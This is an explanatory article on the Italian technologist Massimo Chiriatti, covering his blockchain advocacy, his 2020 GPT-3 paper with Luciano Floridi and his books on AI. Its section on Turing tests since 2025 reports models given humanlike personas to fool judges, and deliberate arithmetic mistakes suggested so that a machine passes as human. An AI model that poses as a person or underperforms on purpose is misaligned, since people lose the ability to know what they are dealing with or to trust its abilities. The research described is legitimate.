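# Massimo Chiriatti's career and writing on artificial intelligence

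## Career at IBM and Lenovo, teaching and government advice on blockchain

Massimo Chiriatti is an Italian technologist who works for the computer maker Lenovo and writes about artificial intelligence for general readers. Researchers outside Italy know him mainly for "GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences", a short paper he published with the philosopher Luciano Floridi in 2020. The paper is about a text-writing program that the American company OpenAI had released earlier that year, and it became a standard citation in work on language models such as GPT-3. Chiriatti has also written two books on AI, and he later introduced the name "System 0" for the idea that AI shapes what people think about before they start thinking.

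Chiriatti came to AI from industry. Before his public work focused mainly on AI, he was best known in Italy for blockchain, on which he wrote a manifesto and advised the government.

### Posts, teaching and journalism

In 2020 Chiriatti was University Programs Leader and chief technology officer for Blockchain and Digital Currencies at IBM Italia. He joined Lenovo in October 2021, according to *Massimo Chiriatti*, his contributor profile at UNLEASH, a publication about the future of work. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists his title at Lenovo in Italy as Chief Technology and Innovation Officer for the Infrastructure Solutions Group.

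Chiriatti's job at Lenovo covers one division in one country. The chief technologist for the whole group is Tolga Kurtoglu, whom Lenovo (2024) appointed in July 2024 to succeed Yong Rui. Chiriatti's division sells servers, data storage and high-performance computing, which 3BL Media's *Lenovo*, a company profile, presents as part of the firm's AI range. According to UNLEASH, Chiriatti's task is to define the division's technological vision while Lenovo tries to turn itself from a hardware vendor into a provider of services. He describes himself as in constant contact with the top executives of Italy's largest companies. He therefore has a commercial interest in how firms adopt AI, which is relevant to his writing about how they should adopt it.

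He seems to have stayed in the post. His speaker page for the AI Week conference, online in April 2026, still lists him at Lenovo with nearly the same title.

Alongside his job, Chiriatti has taught at two Italian universities. In January 2024 he was an adjunct professor at Luiss, in Rome, where he taught ethics for AI in the master's degree in Data Science and Management, and at the Università Cattolica, where he taught in a master's degree in computing for linguists. AI Week's organisers describe his teaching in the past tense, so he may have stopped since. He also speaks at trade and education events. On 25 January 2024 he spoke about AI's impact on higher education at Bett, a British education technology show.

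Most of his journalism was for *Il Sole 24 Ore*, the financial daily of Confindustria, the Italian employers' federation. He also edited *Le monete virtuali – Lezioni di futuro*, an insert on virtual currencies for the paper's innovation section, Nòva100, and contributed to The Cryptonomist, a cryptocurrency news site. His first manifesto was about blockchain, and in 2022 he co-wrote one on AI.

### The blockchain manifesto of 2018

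A blockchain is a digital record that is copied across many computers and whose past entries are very hard to alter. New entries go into a block, which also carries a short code computed from the contents of the block before it. Changing an old entry therefore changes the code for its block and breaks the link to everything that came later. The other computers detect the mismatch with their own copies and reject the altered version. *Attualità e prospettive della Blockchain per la crescita dell'economia italiana* (2021), a white paper from the Italian IT industry association Anitec-Assinform, also defines the technology by its linked blocks and past entries that nobody can rewrite.

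The computers also need a rule for agreeing on which block comes next. This rule replaces the bank, notary or registry office that would otherwise vouch for the record. Anyone may take part in an open network such as Bitcoin, the first blockchain, but companies usually prefer "permissioned" networks, which are limited to approved members.

Chiriatti published his manifesto in favour of blockchain in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, the employers' newspaper, on 12 August 2018 with Marco Bentivogli, then general secretary of the metalworkers' union Fim-Cisl. They hoped to start a public debate. Six days later, Kaufmann (2018) interviewed Chiriatti about it for The Cryptonomist in *A Blockchain Manifesto*. The venue was friendly, since Chiriatti wrote for it, and the questions did not press him much, but his answers explained the reasoning behind the manifesto.

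The manifesto's central claim is that a blockchain that records information is "a new digital public good", a piece of infrastructure that grows with use instead of wearing out. Chiriatti based this on the economics of information. Information costs something to produce, but spreading it over digital media costs nothing, and one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else. He added that it gains value as it spreads. He also discussed the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more of it. Citing research by Primavera De Filippi at Harvard, he argued that blockchain lets people design new and more transparent incentives, under which the users of a shared resource could govern it themselves.

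Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for others and nobody can be shut out. Reading an open blockchain meets both conditions, but writing to one does not, because each block has limited room and users compete for it through fees. Chiriatti named scalability and unstable transaction costs among the reasons businesses had drifted away from cryptocurrencies. A permissioned network fails the second condition because its owners choose who gets in. The tragedy of the commons is also an awkward match, because it concerns things that people use up, like pasture or fish stocks, and Chiriatti's premise was that nobody uses up information. The harder problem with public goods is who pays for them. Bitcoin rewards the computers that maintain its record with new coins. The argument is therefore strongest for open networks that run on a cryptocurrency, which were the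 networks companies were leaving in 2018.

The economist Leonardo Becchetti replied in the same newspaper two days after the manifesto. In *Perché la blockchain chiede un nuovo «patto sociale»*, Becchetti (2018) accepted the description of blockchain as a public good and extended it, arguing that official figures badly understate how much richer free digital goods have made people. But he questioned whether majority approval always brings out good practice. He thought it would where users can check quality for themselves, as with technical products or contracts, and much less so in culture, ideas or politics. He was also concerned that a technology that removes intermediaries removes their jobs, and he wanted a new "social pact" with rigorous training, universal access to digital goods and a safety net that helps people back into work. Neither point refutes the manifesto, but a union leader's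 readers would most want an answer about jobs, and calling blockchain a public good does not provide one.

Chiriatti was more careful about where to use the technology. He told Kaufmann that it should not serve as a shortcut and is "only the last tool to be used where it can bring value", because blockchain does not replace the checks along a supply chain. People still have to inspect the goods and agree on what happened to them before the blockchain locks in what they agreed. He applied this to "Made in Italy", the label of origin for Italian goods. Verifiers now collect information from every producer after the fact, whereas a blockchain could give a view of a material "from birth". This requires linking each physical object, and the intermediate goods that go into it, to digital records with barcodes or electronic tags. He called this link crucial. It is also the weak spot, because if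 someone puts a genuine tag on a counterfeit cheese, the blockchain will preserve the false entry.

The advice was less enthusiastic about blockchain than IBM's marketing from around the same time. *Blockchain*, an interview that the IBM subsidiary Intesa published with its general manager, Pietro Lanza, cites an IBM survey of more than 1,600 managers in which over 60% of the companies involved expected to have a blockchain system in production by 2020. Lanza listed TradeLens, a network for tracking shipping containers, among the flagship projects. IBM and its partner, the shipping company Maersk, shut it down in early 2023.

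Chiriatti also predicted that cryptocurrency and blockchain would come back together, "but it will take some time". They had arrived together in 2008, in the paper by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto that proposed Bitcoin, and had separated as businesses looked for privacy, speed and predictable costs. He expected them to reunite through experiments with stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers try to hold their price steady against an ordinary currency such as the dollar. In payments, at least, this has largely come true. PayPal launched a dollar stablecoin on the public Ethereum network in 2023, and the United States passed a federal law for stablecoin issuers in 2025.

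### The ministry's group of experts

On 27 September 2018, six weeks after the blockchain manifesto, Italy joined a European partnership on blockchain. The next day the economic development ministry (Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico) invited applications for a group of up to thirty experts to help write a national strategy. The invitation, *Avviso pubblico per la manifestazione d'interesse per la selezione di 30 componenti*, set aside ten seats for business, ten for research, universities and public administration, and ten for unions, consumers and other parts of civil society.

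Applicants had a month to send a CV and a letter of at most two pages with their reasons for applying and some first policy ideas. Three ministry officials judged the applications on proven expertise in blockchain and proven ability to speak for the interests the applicant represented. People with a conflict of interest could not apply. The minister, Luigi Di Maio, then appointed the members by decree. They served without pay for six months, a term the ministry could extend until the strategy was ready.

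The ministry published the names in December 2018, according to CoinDesk's *Italy Announces 30 Experts to Lead National Blockchain Strategy*. The group first met on 21 January 2019, according to Pellicanò's *Ministry of Economic Development sets up two groups of experts* (2019). The Cryptonomist's report on the meeting listed "Massimo Chiriatti of IBM Italy" among the thirty members. Intesa's interview confirms that he was one of the experts working with the ministry, and his CV of January 2024 still lists the membership.

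According to The Cryptonomist, most of the members had legal backgrounds and were thinking about regulation. Chiriatti proposed that the group choose a few use cases together and test them down to the details of implementation, so that the work would not remain theoretical. He also asked his colleagues to concentrate on the "why yes" and leave the "why not" for later. This seems to conflict with his view, stated the previous August, that blockchain is the last tool to reach for, which requires asking "why not" first to see whether an ordinary database would do. Perhaps he was only trying to get a group of thirty people to begin work.

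The ministry wanted a strategy by the end of March 2019, which almost everyone at the meeting thought was too soon. It did prove too soon, and the group's summary for public consultation, *Proposte per la Strategia italiana in materia di tecnologie basate su registri*, dates from 2020. The summary is a collective text, so it is not a reliable guide to Chiriatti's own views.

The group based its case for blockchain on what it called the cost of trust. Two parties who do not know each other must pay somehow for assurance that a deal will go through. Where this assurance makes up much of a transaction's cost, a shared record that neither party can alter may save money. Lower costs could also make very small exchanges worthwhile. The group cited a Politecnico di Milano count of more than 1,000 blockchain projects since 2016, with 56% more new projects in 2019 than in 2018. It also listed four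 obstacles in Italy, taken from an OECD study: uncertain rules, poor awareness, lack of finance and lack of skills.

Its recommendations followed from those obstacles. On rules, the experts wanted more "sandboxes", test settings in which firms can try out a product before the regulations for it exist. Italian law already provided for these in financial technology, and the group suggested looking at manufacturing and cars as well. The group also asked for a legal definition of tokens that give access to a good or service, and for lighter money-laundering checks on small conversions of cryptocurrency. It wanted Italy to press for a review of European data protection law, because the law lets people demand that an organisation delete data about them, while blockchains are designed to make deletion nearly impossible.

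The group proposed that the National Innovation Fund open a dedicated spending line for blockchain, but did not say how large it should be. It also wanted blockchain taught in secondary schools and universities, and a single national body to coordinate policy on new technologies.

The group recommended using blockchain to trace food and other Italian goods, to fight counterfeits and foreign products that only sound Italian. It also saw uses in local energy trading, copyright, and identity checks that one bank could carry out and others reuse. It thought Italy should urge the European Central Bank to evaluate a central bank digital currency, which is electronic money issued by the central bank itself, as a competitor to cash.

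The experts rejected the common belief that cryptography alone makes a blockchain secure, and recommended that a public body assess the security of each type. They wanted controlled access for public services that depend on state registers for identification. They also tried to identify where blockchain is preferable to a central database. But their stated aim was mass adoption, and their list, which ranges from building sites to loyalty schemes, is hard to reconcile with using blockchain only as a last resort.

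Not much seems to have come of it. *Il futuro della blockchain* (2021), a white paper from Assolombarda, the employers' association of the Milan area, reports that the ministry was still defining the strategy in February 2021. There is little sign that the ministry ever adopted a final version. AgID, the state's digital agency, later worked with other public bodies on a shared Italian blockchain infrastructure, and in June 2023 the renamed ministry, MIMIT (2023), moved to support research projects in blockchain and other emerging technologies. It is unclear whether the thirty experts influenced either effort, since Italy had signed up to European cooperation on blockchain before the group existed.

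The market also cooled, and Chiriatti's advice to Kaufmann has held up better than the group's hopes. Engineering's *Blockchain*, a white paper from an Italian IT company with an interest in selling blockchain systems, acknowledges that the first hype has passed, that trials are fewer and more focused, and that many applications remain experimental.

### Language models and the two systems of thought

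Chiriatti's later writing on AI draws on two ideas that other people developed. The first is the language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies to prompts. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares its prediction with the real one and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to do slightly better. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. To write, the program picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The second idea is the distinction between System 1 and System 2, labels that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognising at once that a face is angry. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, which most people need to multiply 17 by 24. Kahneman meant the two as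 convenient names for ways of thinking, not as separate parts of the brain.

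## The 2020 paper with Luciano Floridi on the limits of GPT-3

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to researchers in June 2020. Chiriatti, then at IBM Italia, and Floridi, then at the University of Oxford, tried it before writing their paper, *GPT-3*. They defend an empirical claim, that certain questions can still reveal that a respondent is a machine, and a conceptual claim, that good performance does not show a machine to be intelligent. The empirical claim has become less convincing since then. Nobody has refuted the conceptual claim, but it is hard to say what would refute it.

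### The argument from the mowed lawn

Floridi and Chiriatti begin with the example of a mowed lawn. Either Alice mowed it or Ambrogio did. Ambrogio is a robotic mower, a real product that Floridi owns. The two have almost nothing in common, but the lawn looks the same either way, so nobody can tell from it with full certainty which one did the mowing.

Floridi and Chiriatti call such a process irreversible, a term they borrow from computing. A NOT gate, a circuit that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is reversible because its input can always be determined from its output. An XOR gate takes two inputs and outputs 1 only if they differ. It is irreversible because an output of 1 could come from 0 and 1 or from 1 and 0, so the input cannot be determined from the output.

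Floridi and Chiriatti then treat a question as the process and the answer as its output. "2 + 2 = ?", "what is the capital of France?" and "do you like ice cream?" are irreversible questions, because a person and a machine can give the same answers, and even a wrong answer does not reveal its source. Other questions, such as how many feet fit in a shoe or what one can do with a shoe, require an understanding of meaning and context, and perhaps some experience of the world. They call these semantic questions and argue that the answers may reveal that the source is a machine, "at least until now".

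The paper discusses the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. Floridi and Chiriatti write that he was wrong, and that claims that a machine has passed often rest on bad questions. One of them was a judge in 2014, when some people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. A BBC journalist had asked it whether it believed in God and whether it liked ice cream, questions that a machine could have got through by answering yes or no at random.

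Floridi and Chiriatti expected that semantic questions might one day stop distinguishing humans from machines, and their conceptual claim allows for this. They argue that failing the Turing test rules out intelligence in a machine but passing does not prove it, just as mowing a lawn well does not make the robot Ambrogio like the human Alice. In their view, AI separates the ability to solve a problem from any need to be intelligent to do so. The paper credits this idea to an article Floridi published in 2017.

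### Three tests and two literary experiments

Chiriatti and Floridi tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics. It solved x + 4 = 10 correctly, but for x + 40000 = 100000 it gave 50000 instead of 60000. They attributed the error to its reliance on statistical patterns.

Floridi and Chiriatti tested GPT-3's grasp of meaning with a question about feet and shoes. It produced a scene in which a man tells a boy that the answer is ten, and that a yard has ten inches. They considered this irrelevant text from a system that associates words without understanding them. They tested its ethics by asking what it thought about black people. The output was an interview with a man who did not want to be around them and saw nothing wrong with racial slurs he had grown up hearing. They concluded that GPT-3 had learned from human writing and reproduced some of the worst of it. They judged it an extraordinary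 piece of technology, but about as intelligent as "an old typewriter".

GPT-3's prose impressed Floridi and Chiriatti much more. They gave it the first sentence of *Sanditon*, Jane Austen's unfinished novel, in which a carriage overturns on a rough lane. GPT-3's continuation differed from Austen's, notably in what the accident did to the passengers, but they found it a sensible guess from one sentence. They also gave it the first four lines of a sonnet by Dante. They called the result intriguing, and the Italian in general impressive for a system probably trained mostly on English.

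The three tests are thin as experiments because Floridi and Chiriatti print illustrative outputs without saying how many prompts they tried or how typical these responses were. They mention further trials on stereotypes but give no counts. They also leave out the model's settings, including its "temperature", which controls how often it picks a less likely next word. GPT-3 gives the same, most predictable continuation every time at a temperature of zero, and its output becomes less predictable as the temperature rises. The outputs therefore show that GPT-3 could fail in these ways, but not how often it did.

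### Objections to the tests and to reversibility

Blunt (2021) replied in detail in *Imitating Imitation*, noting that the shoe prompt ended with a stray closing quotation mark. The prompt also began without a capital letter, so it read like the end of a character's speech in a story. GPT-3 continues texts, so it continued the story. It did the same in the ethics test, where the racist views belong to a character being interviewed. Blunt agreed that GPT-3 could produce vile material but did not think this example showed it.

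Blunt had no access to GPT-3, so he tried the shoe question on its weaker predecessor, GPT-2. When he formatted the question with the labels "Question" and "Answer", GPT-2 replied "One" on the first attempt and attributed the answer to the journalist H. L. Mencken.

Blunt pointed out that the mathematics test probed a weakness OpenAI had already measured. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, but only about 10% of five-digit sums. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit subtraction problems and found only two alongside an answer, so GPT-3 can hardly have been copying. A smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, got only around 10% right at three digits. Blunt inferred that GPT-3 had learned a rough method of its own for small numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a typewriter.

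Blunt also criticized the idea of reversibility itself. If a reversible answer must reveal its source "with full certainty", then no answer outside logic and mathematics qualifies, because evidence about the world always leaves some doubt. If certainty is not required, the lawn analogy adds little to the usual weighing of evidence.

Two critics who replied in 2022 tried to repair the idea by making it a matter of degree. They borrowed from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers hidden traits from people's answers. Suppose an interrogator starts out thinking it equally likely that the respondent is human (H) or not, and then receives answer A. Bayes's rule gives the new probability:

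P(H | A) = P(A | H) / [P(A | H) + P(A | not H)]

If 90% of people would answer "one" to the shoe question and a machine would do so 30% of the time, hearing "one" raises the probability that the respondent is human from 50% to 75%. A question on any subject is informative to the extent that people and machines tend to answer it differently.

This changes which of the paper's questions can distinguish a machine from a person. Arithmetic can expose a machine, because GPT-3 made mistakes with the trailing zeros in 100000 that people rarely make. Obscure trivia can expose a machine that knows more than a person would. Even yes-or-no questions can help. When Salvador Dalí appeared on an American quiz show in 1957 and answered yes to nearly everything, a blindfolded panellist eventually asked whether he was a human being.

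The same critics argued that GPT-3 had some semantic ability. To predict text well, they argued, a model has to compress an enormous number of word probabilities, and it can do this only by picking up regularities, including regularities of meaning, as in translation. They also found that "one" became GPT-3's most probable reply about the shoe when the prompt made clear that the question should be answered. They thought GPT-3's real weakness was truth, because its training rewarded plausible continuations and nothing in a text reliably marks it as being about the actual world. GPT-3 said that the British politician John Prescott was born in Hull, where he had studied and which he later represented in Parliament, but he was born in Prestatyn. Their diagnosis seems to fit the GPT-3 of 2020 better than a total absence of meaning does, since the error depends on a real connection between Prescott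 and Hull.

### Turing tests since 2025

Better experiments have since cast serious doubt on the empirical claim. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions, according to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release on the 2026 journal version.

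Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues report the main contrary result in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). They followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit, and their interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. For comparison, they also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. They suspect that other teams' machines passed because of five-minute limits.

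Their own data give that explanation little support, since the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator got it right. The choice of model and prompt looks more important. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers had told it to answer formally in at most two sentences. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a later replication by Jones and Bergen with fifteen-minute games, in which interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 in 41% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 44%. Both models still passed, though by less than GPT-4.5 had. Because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, the comparison cannot show how much the extra time helped.

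For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Finnish experiment with no time limit and a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had made things easier for the model by matching the length of its answers to the human's. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine, but not a success rate close to 36 out of 37.

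Segersven and Henttonen also recorded how the judges decided, which bears on semantic questions. Judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings, were right slightly more often than wrong. Those who looked for bodily or sensory experience of the world, the closest match to the shoe question, did no better than chance, though judges did this in only 14 of 178 rounds. Language was the worst guide, as judges who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were right in only 2 of 23 rounds. However, in an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, a language model could produce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

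Questions about lived experience may still help a little, especially when the judge knows an activity from the inside, but they no longer distinguish people from machines as reliably as Floridi and Chiriatti's argument required. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 comparisons across six tasks, from conversation to estimating colours. They found that the gap between people and AI was shrinking, though this does not mean that machines now match people at everything.

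AI's mathematical ability has improved even more. In 2026 AI systems proved results that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so GPT-3's failure to solve x + 40000 = 100000 is little evidence about language models in general. If a mathematical question exposes a machine today, it will probably be because the answer is too good. Turing foresaw this in 1950 and suggested that a machine playing the imitation game should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Temtsin and colleagues note that one team did much the same with GPT-4 by telling it that it was "pretty bad at math".

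### Agency without intelligence

None of this directly affects the conceptual claim, and some of the results support it. In the San Diego experiments, ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled interrogators about 23% of the time, compared with 21% for the far more capable GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 fooled them 73% of the time with a persona but only 36% without one. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that models won by making mistakes as a person would. The persona was a few paragraphs of instructions, which can hardly have doubled GPT-4.5's intelligence, so passing the test is poor evidence of intelligence, as Floridi and Chiriatti held.

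But the same figures undermine the other half of their rule, that a machine that fails the test is disqualified. GPT-4.5 would be disqualified without its persona and eligible with it. A machine could also fail just for being unlike a person, such as by multiplying too fast.

*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes three positions on whether language models have passed the Turing test. Some people think they have and therefore show signs of thinking, some think they have but are not intelligent, and some think no model has passed. Floridi and Chiriatti held the third position in 2020, but their argument now commits them to the second.

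Whether that position is right depends on what "intelligence" means, which the paper does little to clarify. It treats being intelligent, conscious, aware and sensitive as though GPT-3 must have all of these or none. If intelligence means the ability to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems, then solving them is direct evidence of it, and the mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence. Ambrogio is a poor comparison by this definition because it can only mow. If intelligence requires awareness, no proof or conversation will settle whether a system is intelligent.

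Evidence could help settle whether a model understands what it writes. Floridi and Chiriatti insist that how a machine gets its result matters, so its inner workings are relevant. The subtraction scores already count against simple copying. Researchers can also look inside a model for a representation of the things its text describes, and check whether changing that representation changes the answers accordingly. A positive result would not show that the model feels anything, but it would make the claim that it works "without any understanding" much harder to defend.

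Floridi has kept to this position and summed it up in the title of a later paper, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023). He argues there that ChatGPT and its rivals are a new kind of agent, able to act successfully and to improve through feedback without understanding anything. He contrasts them with a sea wave, which also makes a difference to the world but cannot learn to make a better one. As evidence that they understand nothing, he gave a riddle that ChatGPT had failed, about the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, though he conceded that errors of this kind soon get fixed. He also wrote "Forget passing the Turing Test", but GPT-4.5 passed it two years later. Floridi treats failures as evidence that the systems lack understanding, but does not treat successes as evidence that they have it. That is consistent with seeing the test as necessary but insufficient, but it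 means that no improvement in the systems could ever count against him.

Floridi has since moved to Yale and shifted his emphasis to practical questions. In *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of his talks, the Moritz College of Law says he proposes that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what they should do as it becomes more common. Wong (2025) objects that Floridi, like many others, simply assumes that artificial systems are agents that can act. If acting requires intentions, as many philosophers believe, the claim that AI has agency without intelligence needs as much defence as the claim of machine intelligence it was meant to replace.

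### The forecasts

The last part of Floridi and Chiriatti's paper discusses consequences, and it is stronger than their tests. They expected the cost of text to become negligible and "semantic garbage" to spread, from cheap novels to worthless journal articles. By 2025 the problem was familiar enough that Merriam-Webster chose "slop", meaning low-quality content mass-produced with AI, as its word of the year. They also worried that so much text would strain the world's data storage, but this was never likely because text takes up far less space than video.

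Floridi and Chiriatti predicted that writers would move from "cut and paste" to "prompt and collate", writing good instructions and then combining the outputs. A lot of office work is now done this way, but people may not always be the ones writing the prompts. Bergen said the models in his experiments could seem human but were less able to work out what that would take. But Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions, added a rule about length, and it passed.

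The tools for disinformation that Floridi and Chiriatti feared certainly exist. Jones, Bergen's co-author, warns that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. Floridi and Chiriatti also predicted more polarisation and stronger "filter bubbles", in which people see only what suits their views. Turing tests cannot confirm that prediction, because they measure whether a machine can pass for a person, not how its messages affect people's opinions.

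Floridi and Chiriatti were right that readers would often not know who or what had written a text. They suggested marking the machine's share clearly, as restorers do with the repaired parts of an ancient vase. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to mark synthetic text so that software can detect it. They were less reliable on copyright, taking the protection of music by AIVA, an AI composer registered in France and Luxembourg, as a sign that the law was adapting to machine authors. But in March 2025 a US federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright.

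## His books and the claim that AI is an "artificial unconsciousness"

In his own books and essays, Chiriatti has developed the idea behind the GPT-3 paper, that a machine can do a task well without any intelligence. He calls AI an "artificial unconsciousness". He argues that machines understand nothing and have no purposes of their own, so people have to choose the purposes and answer for the results. His first book, though, published a year before the paper, was mainly about work.

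### Algorithms and work

*#Humanless* (2019) is a book of about 140 pages from the Milan publisher Hoepli. Its subtitle, *L'algoritmo egoista* ("the selfish algorithm"), seems to echo Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, and Chiriatti examines algorithms partly through biology. The chapters begin with the algorithm and the human being "one against the other", move to the future of work, and end with "us and it together". In its description of the book, Hoepli rates AI's likely impact well above that of electricity and asks where the *bugiardino* for algorithms is, the leaflet that lists a medicine's side effects. Chiriatti starts from the premise that investment in technology and training has always brought progress and jobs.

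The premise fits the historical record fairly well for whole economies over several decades, but it is less comforting for individual workers. Most handloom weavers in early nineteenth-century England did not get the jobs that industrial growth later created.

Chiriatti was just as optimistic in 2022, when he co-wrote the *Manifesto dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, which is hosted on the website Ninja Marketing. He had written his blockchain manifesto with a union leader, but this time his co-authors were Corrado La Forgia, vice-president of the metalworking employers' federation Federmeccanica; Nicola Intini, a manager and entrepreneur; and Paola Liberace, an expert in digital skills. The manifesto rejects both the "techno-utopianism" that promises too much and the "techno-pessimism" that frightens people, and declares that AI will neither replace nor marginalise human beings. It says that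 AI is to the head what the lever is to the hand, and that it will turn *manodopera* (manual labour, literally "hand-work") into *testadopera* ("head-work").

The manifesto also says that people must keep learning, but it does not settle who should pay for the time this takes. Raffaele Morese made a more concrete proposal as editorialist of Nuovi Lavori's *La nuova frontiera del lavoro* (2022), a newsletter that carried an article by the same four writers. He thought AI chiefly threatened workers over forty and wanted everyone to have a right to long retraining breaks on full pay. Companies, the state and workers would share the cost, and workers could repay their part by retiring later.

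Chiriatti gave his fullest defence of the optimistic view on 21 March 2024, when he testified to the labour committee of Italy's lower house for the Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2024). He said that people can count the tasks a technology takes over but cannot imagine the jobs it will create, just as nobody foresaw most of today's online work. He argued that there will always be new work because human desires are infinite, and that much of it will be in health and care, where people want other people. He concluded that the number of jobs will not fall if the country manages the change carefully.

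Infinite desires guarantee endless demand for goods and services, but not for human labour, because machines may satisfy the new desires more cheaply. The argument therefore depends on the jobs in which people insist on a human. Some of that demand is already going to machines. In 2026 Chiriatti acknowledged that people ask AI about their health and personal lives, partly because they have limited access to services, and he warned against treating it as a substitute for professional care.

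He also gave the committee a rule for dividing work among ordinary software, AI and humans. If a task has clear rules, ordinary software can automate it. If it has no rules but plenty of data, AI can do it. If it has neither, only humans can invent and create. The mathematics of 2026 fits this rule badly, because AI systems have proved many open conjectures without a recipe for the proof or a dataset containing the answer. Mathematics does have strict rules for checking proofs, so perhaps a better test of whether AI can do a task is whether anyone can reliably check the result.

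By 2026 Chiriatti sounded less sure that training would be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Bandieri (2026) for the magazine DiverCity, he said a gap was opening between people who can question AI systems and people who mostly receive their outputs. Retraining "cannot be the only solution", he said, because it puts the burden on individuals and draws attention away from how companies redesign jobs. This view departs from the premise of *#Humanless* and improves on it.

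### The argument for unconsciousness

Luiss University Press published Chiriatti's second book, *Incoscienza artificiale. Come fanno le macchine a prevedere per noi* ("how machines predict for us"), in 2021. Floridi wrote the foreword, and Vincenzo Paglia, a Catholic archbishop who then headed the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, wrote the afterword. The main title has the same initials as *intelligenza artificiale*, and *incoscienza* can mean recklessness as well as unconsciousness.

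According to the publisher's description, it is a mistake to define AI as an intelligent machine that can make decisions in place of people. However sophisticated they become, machines are "mere executors" of instructions that humans give them as numbers and formulas. They have little to do with emotion, courage, responsibility or imagination.

"Mere executors" describes a payroll program better than a language model. Programmers write the procedure that trains a language model but not the rules the model ends up with, and often they cannot say what those rules are. *Machina sapiens* (2024), Heos.it's notice for a book by the computer scientist Nello Cristianini, stresses that systems like ChatGPT turned out to have abilities their makers never intended.

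Chiriatti's account is closer to Cristianini's than the blurb suggests. He gives it in *Artificial unconsciousness*, an English essay for Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated. The essay sorts technology into three levels. Simple tools, such as hammers and scissors, extend a person's manual skill. Automatic tools, such as conventional computers, carry out rules that people have entered. Autonomous tools, such as AI, process information with rules they have "learned" from reality, but they do not choose their own goals. Goals depend on values, which Chiriatti thinks people must decide on.

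The rest of the essay argues that people cannot hand that job over to machines. Machines turn symbols into other symbols without understanding what they mean, and they lack consciousness, which no computation can produce, so their "decisions" are not really decisions.

Like the GPT-3 paper, the essay is inconsistent about what intelligence is. Chiriatti defines it as the ability to accomplish complex objectives, which much AI plainly has. Yet he says voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are not truly intelligent because they do not understand words, and he cites the philosopher John Searle's view that nothing unconscious can be intelligent. The conclusion requires Searle's standard, so it depends mostly on Searle's argument.

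### The Chinese room

Searle published the argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with a very detailed rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes back other characters. His answers are so good that the people outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a program does only what the man does, so in Searle's view running a program can never be enough for understanding.

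The best-known objection is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as no single brain cell needs to understand Chinese for a person to understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this begs the question. If the man's memory now runs a second system that understands Chinese, his report that he understands nothing is not evidence about that system.

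Neither side has a conclusive argument, but the thought experiment is persuasive in large part because the room is easy to picture. In a realistic version, the man would carry out the calculations of a model like GPT-3, which performs roughly one multiplication for each of its 175 billion parameters to produce a single fragment of text. At one multiplication per second, he would need more than 5,500 years for each fragment. Intuitions about what such a strange process could understand are probably unreliable.

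Chiriatti adds an argument of his own, which is easier to test. He says that meaning rests on a vast body of shared experience that people never write down, and that machines cannot learn from data they do not have. This argument weakens as the data improve, unlike Searle's, which would apply however much data a machine had. People's writing also contains many traces of what they leave unsaid, and newer systems learn from images and sound as well as text. Chiriatti predicted in late 2025 that future AI would be "multimodal", meaning that it would handle several of these kinds of data together.

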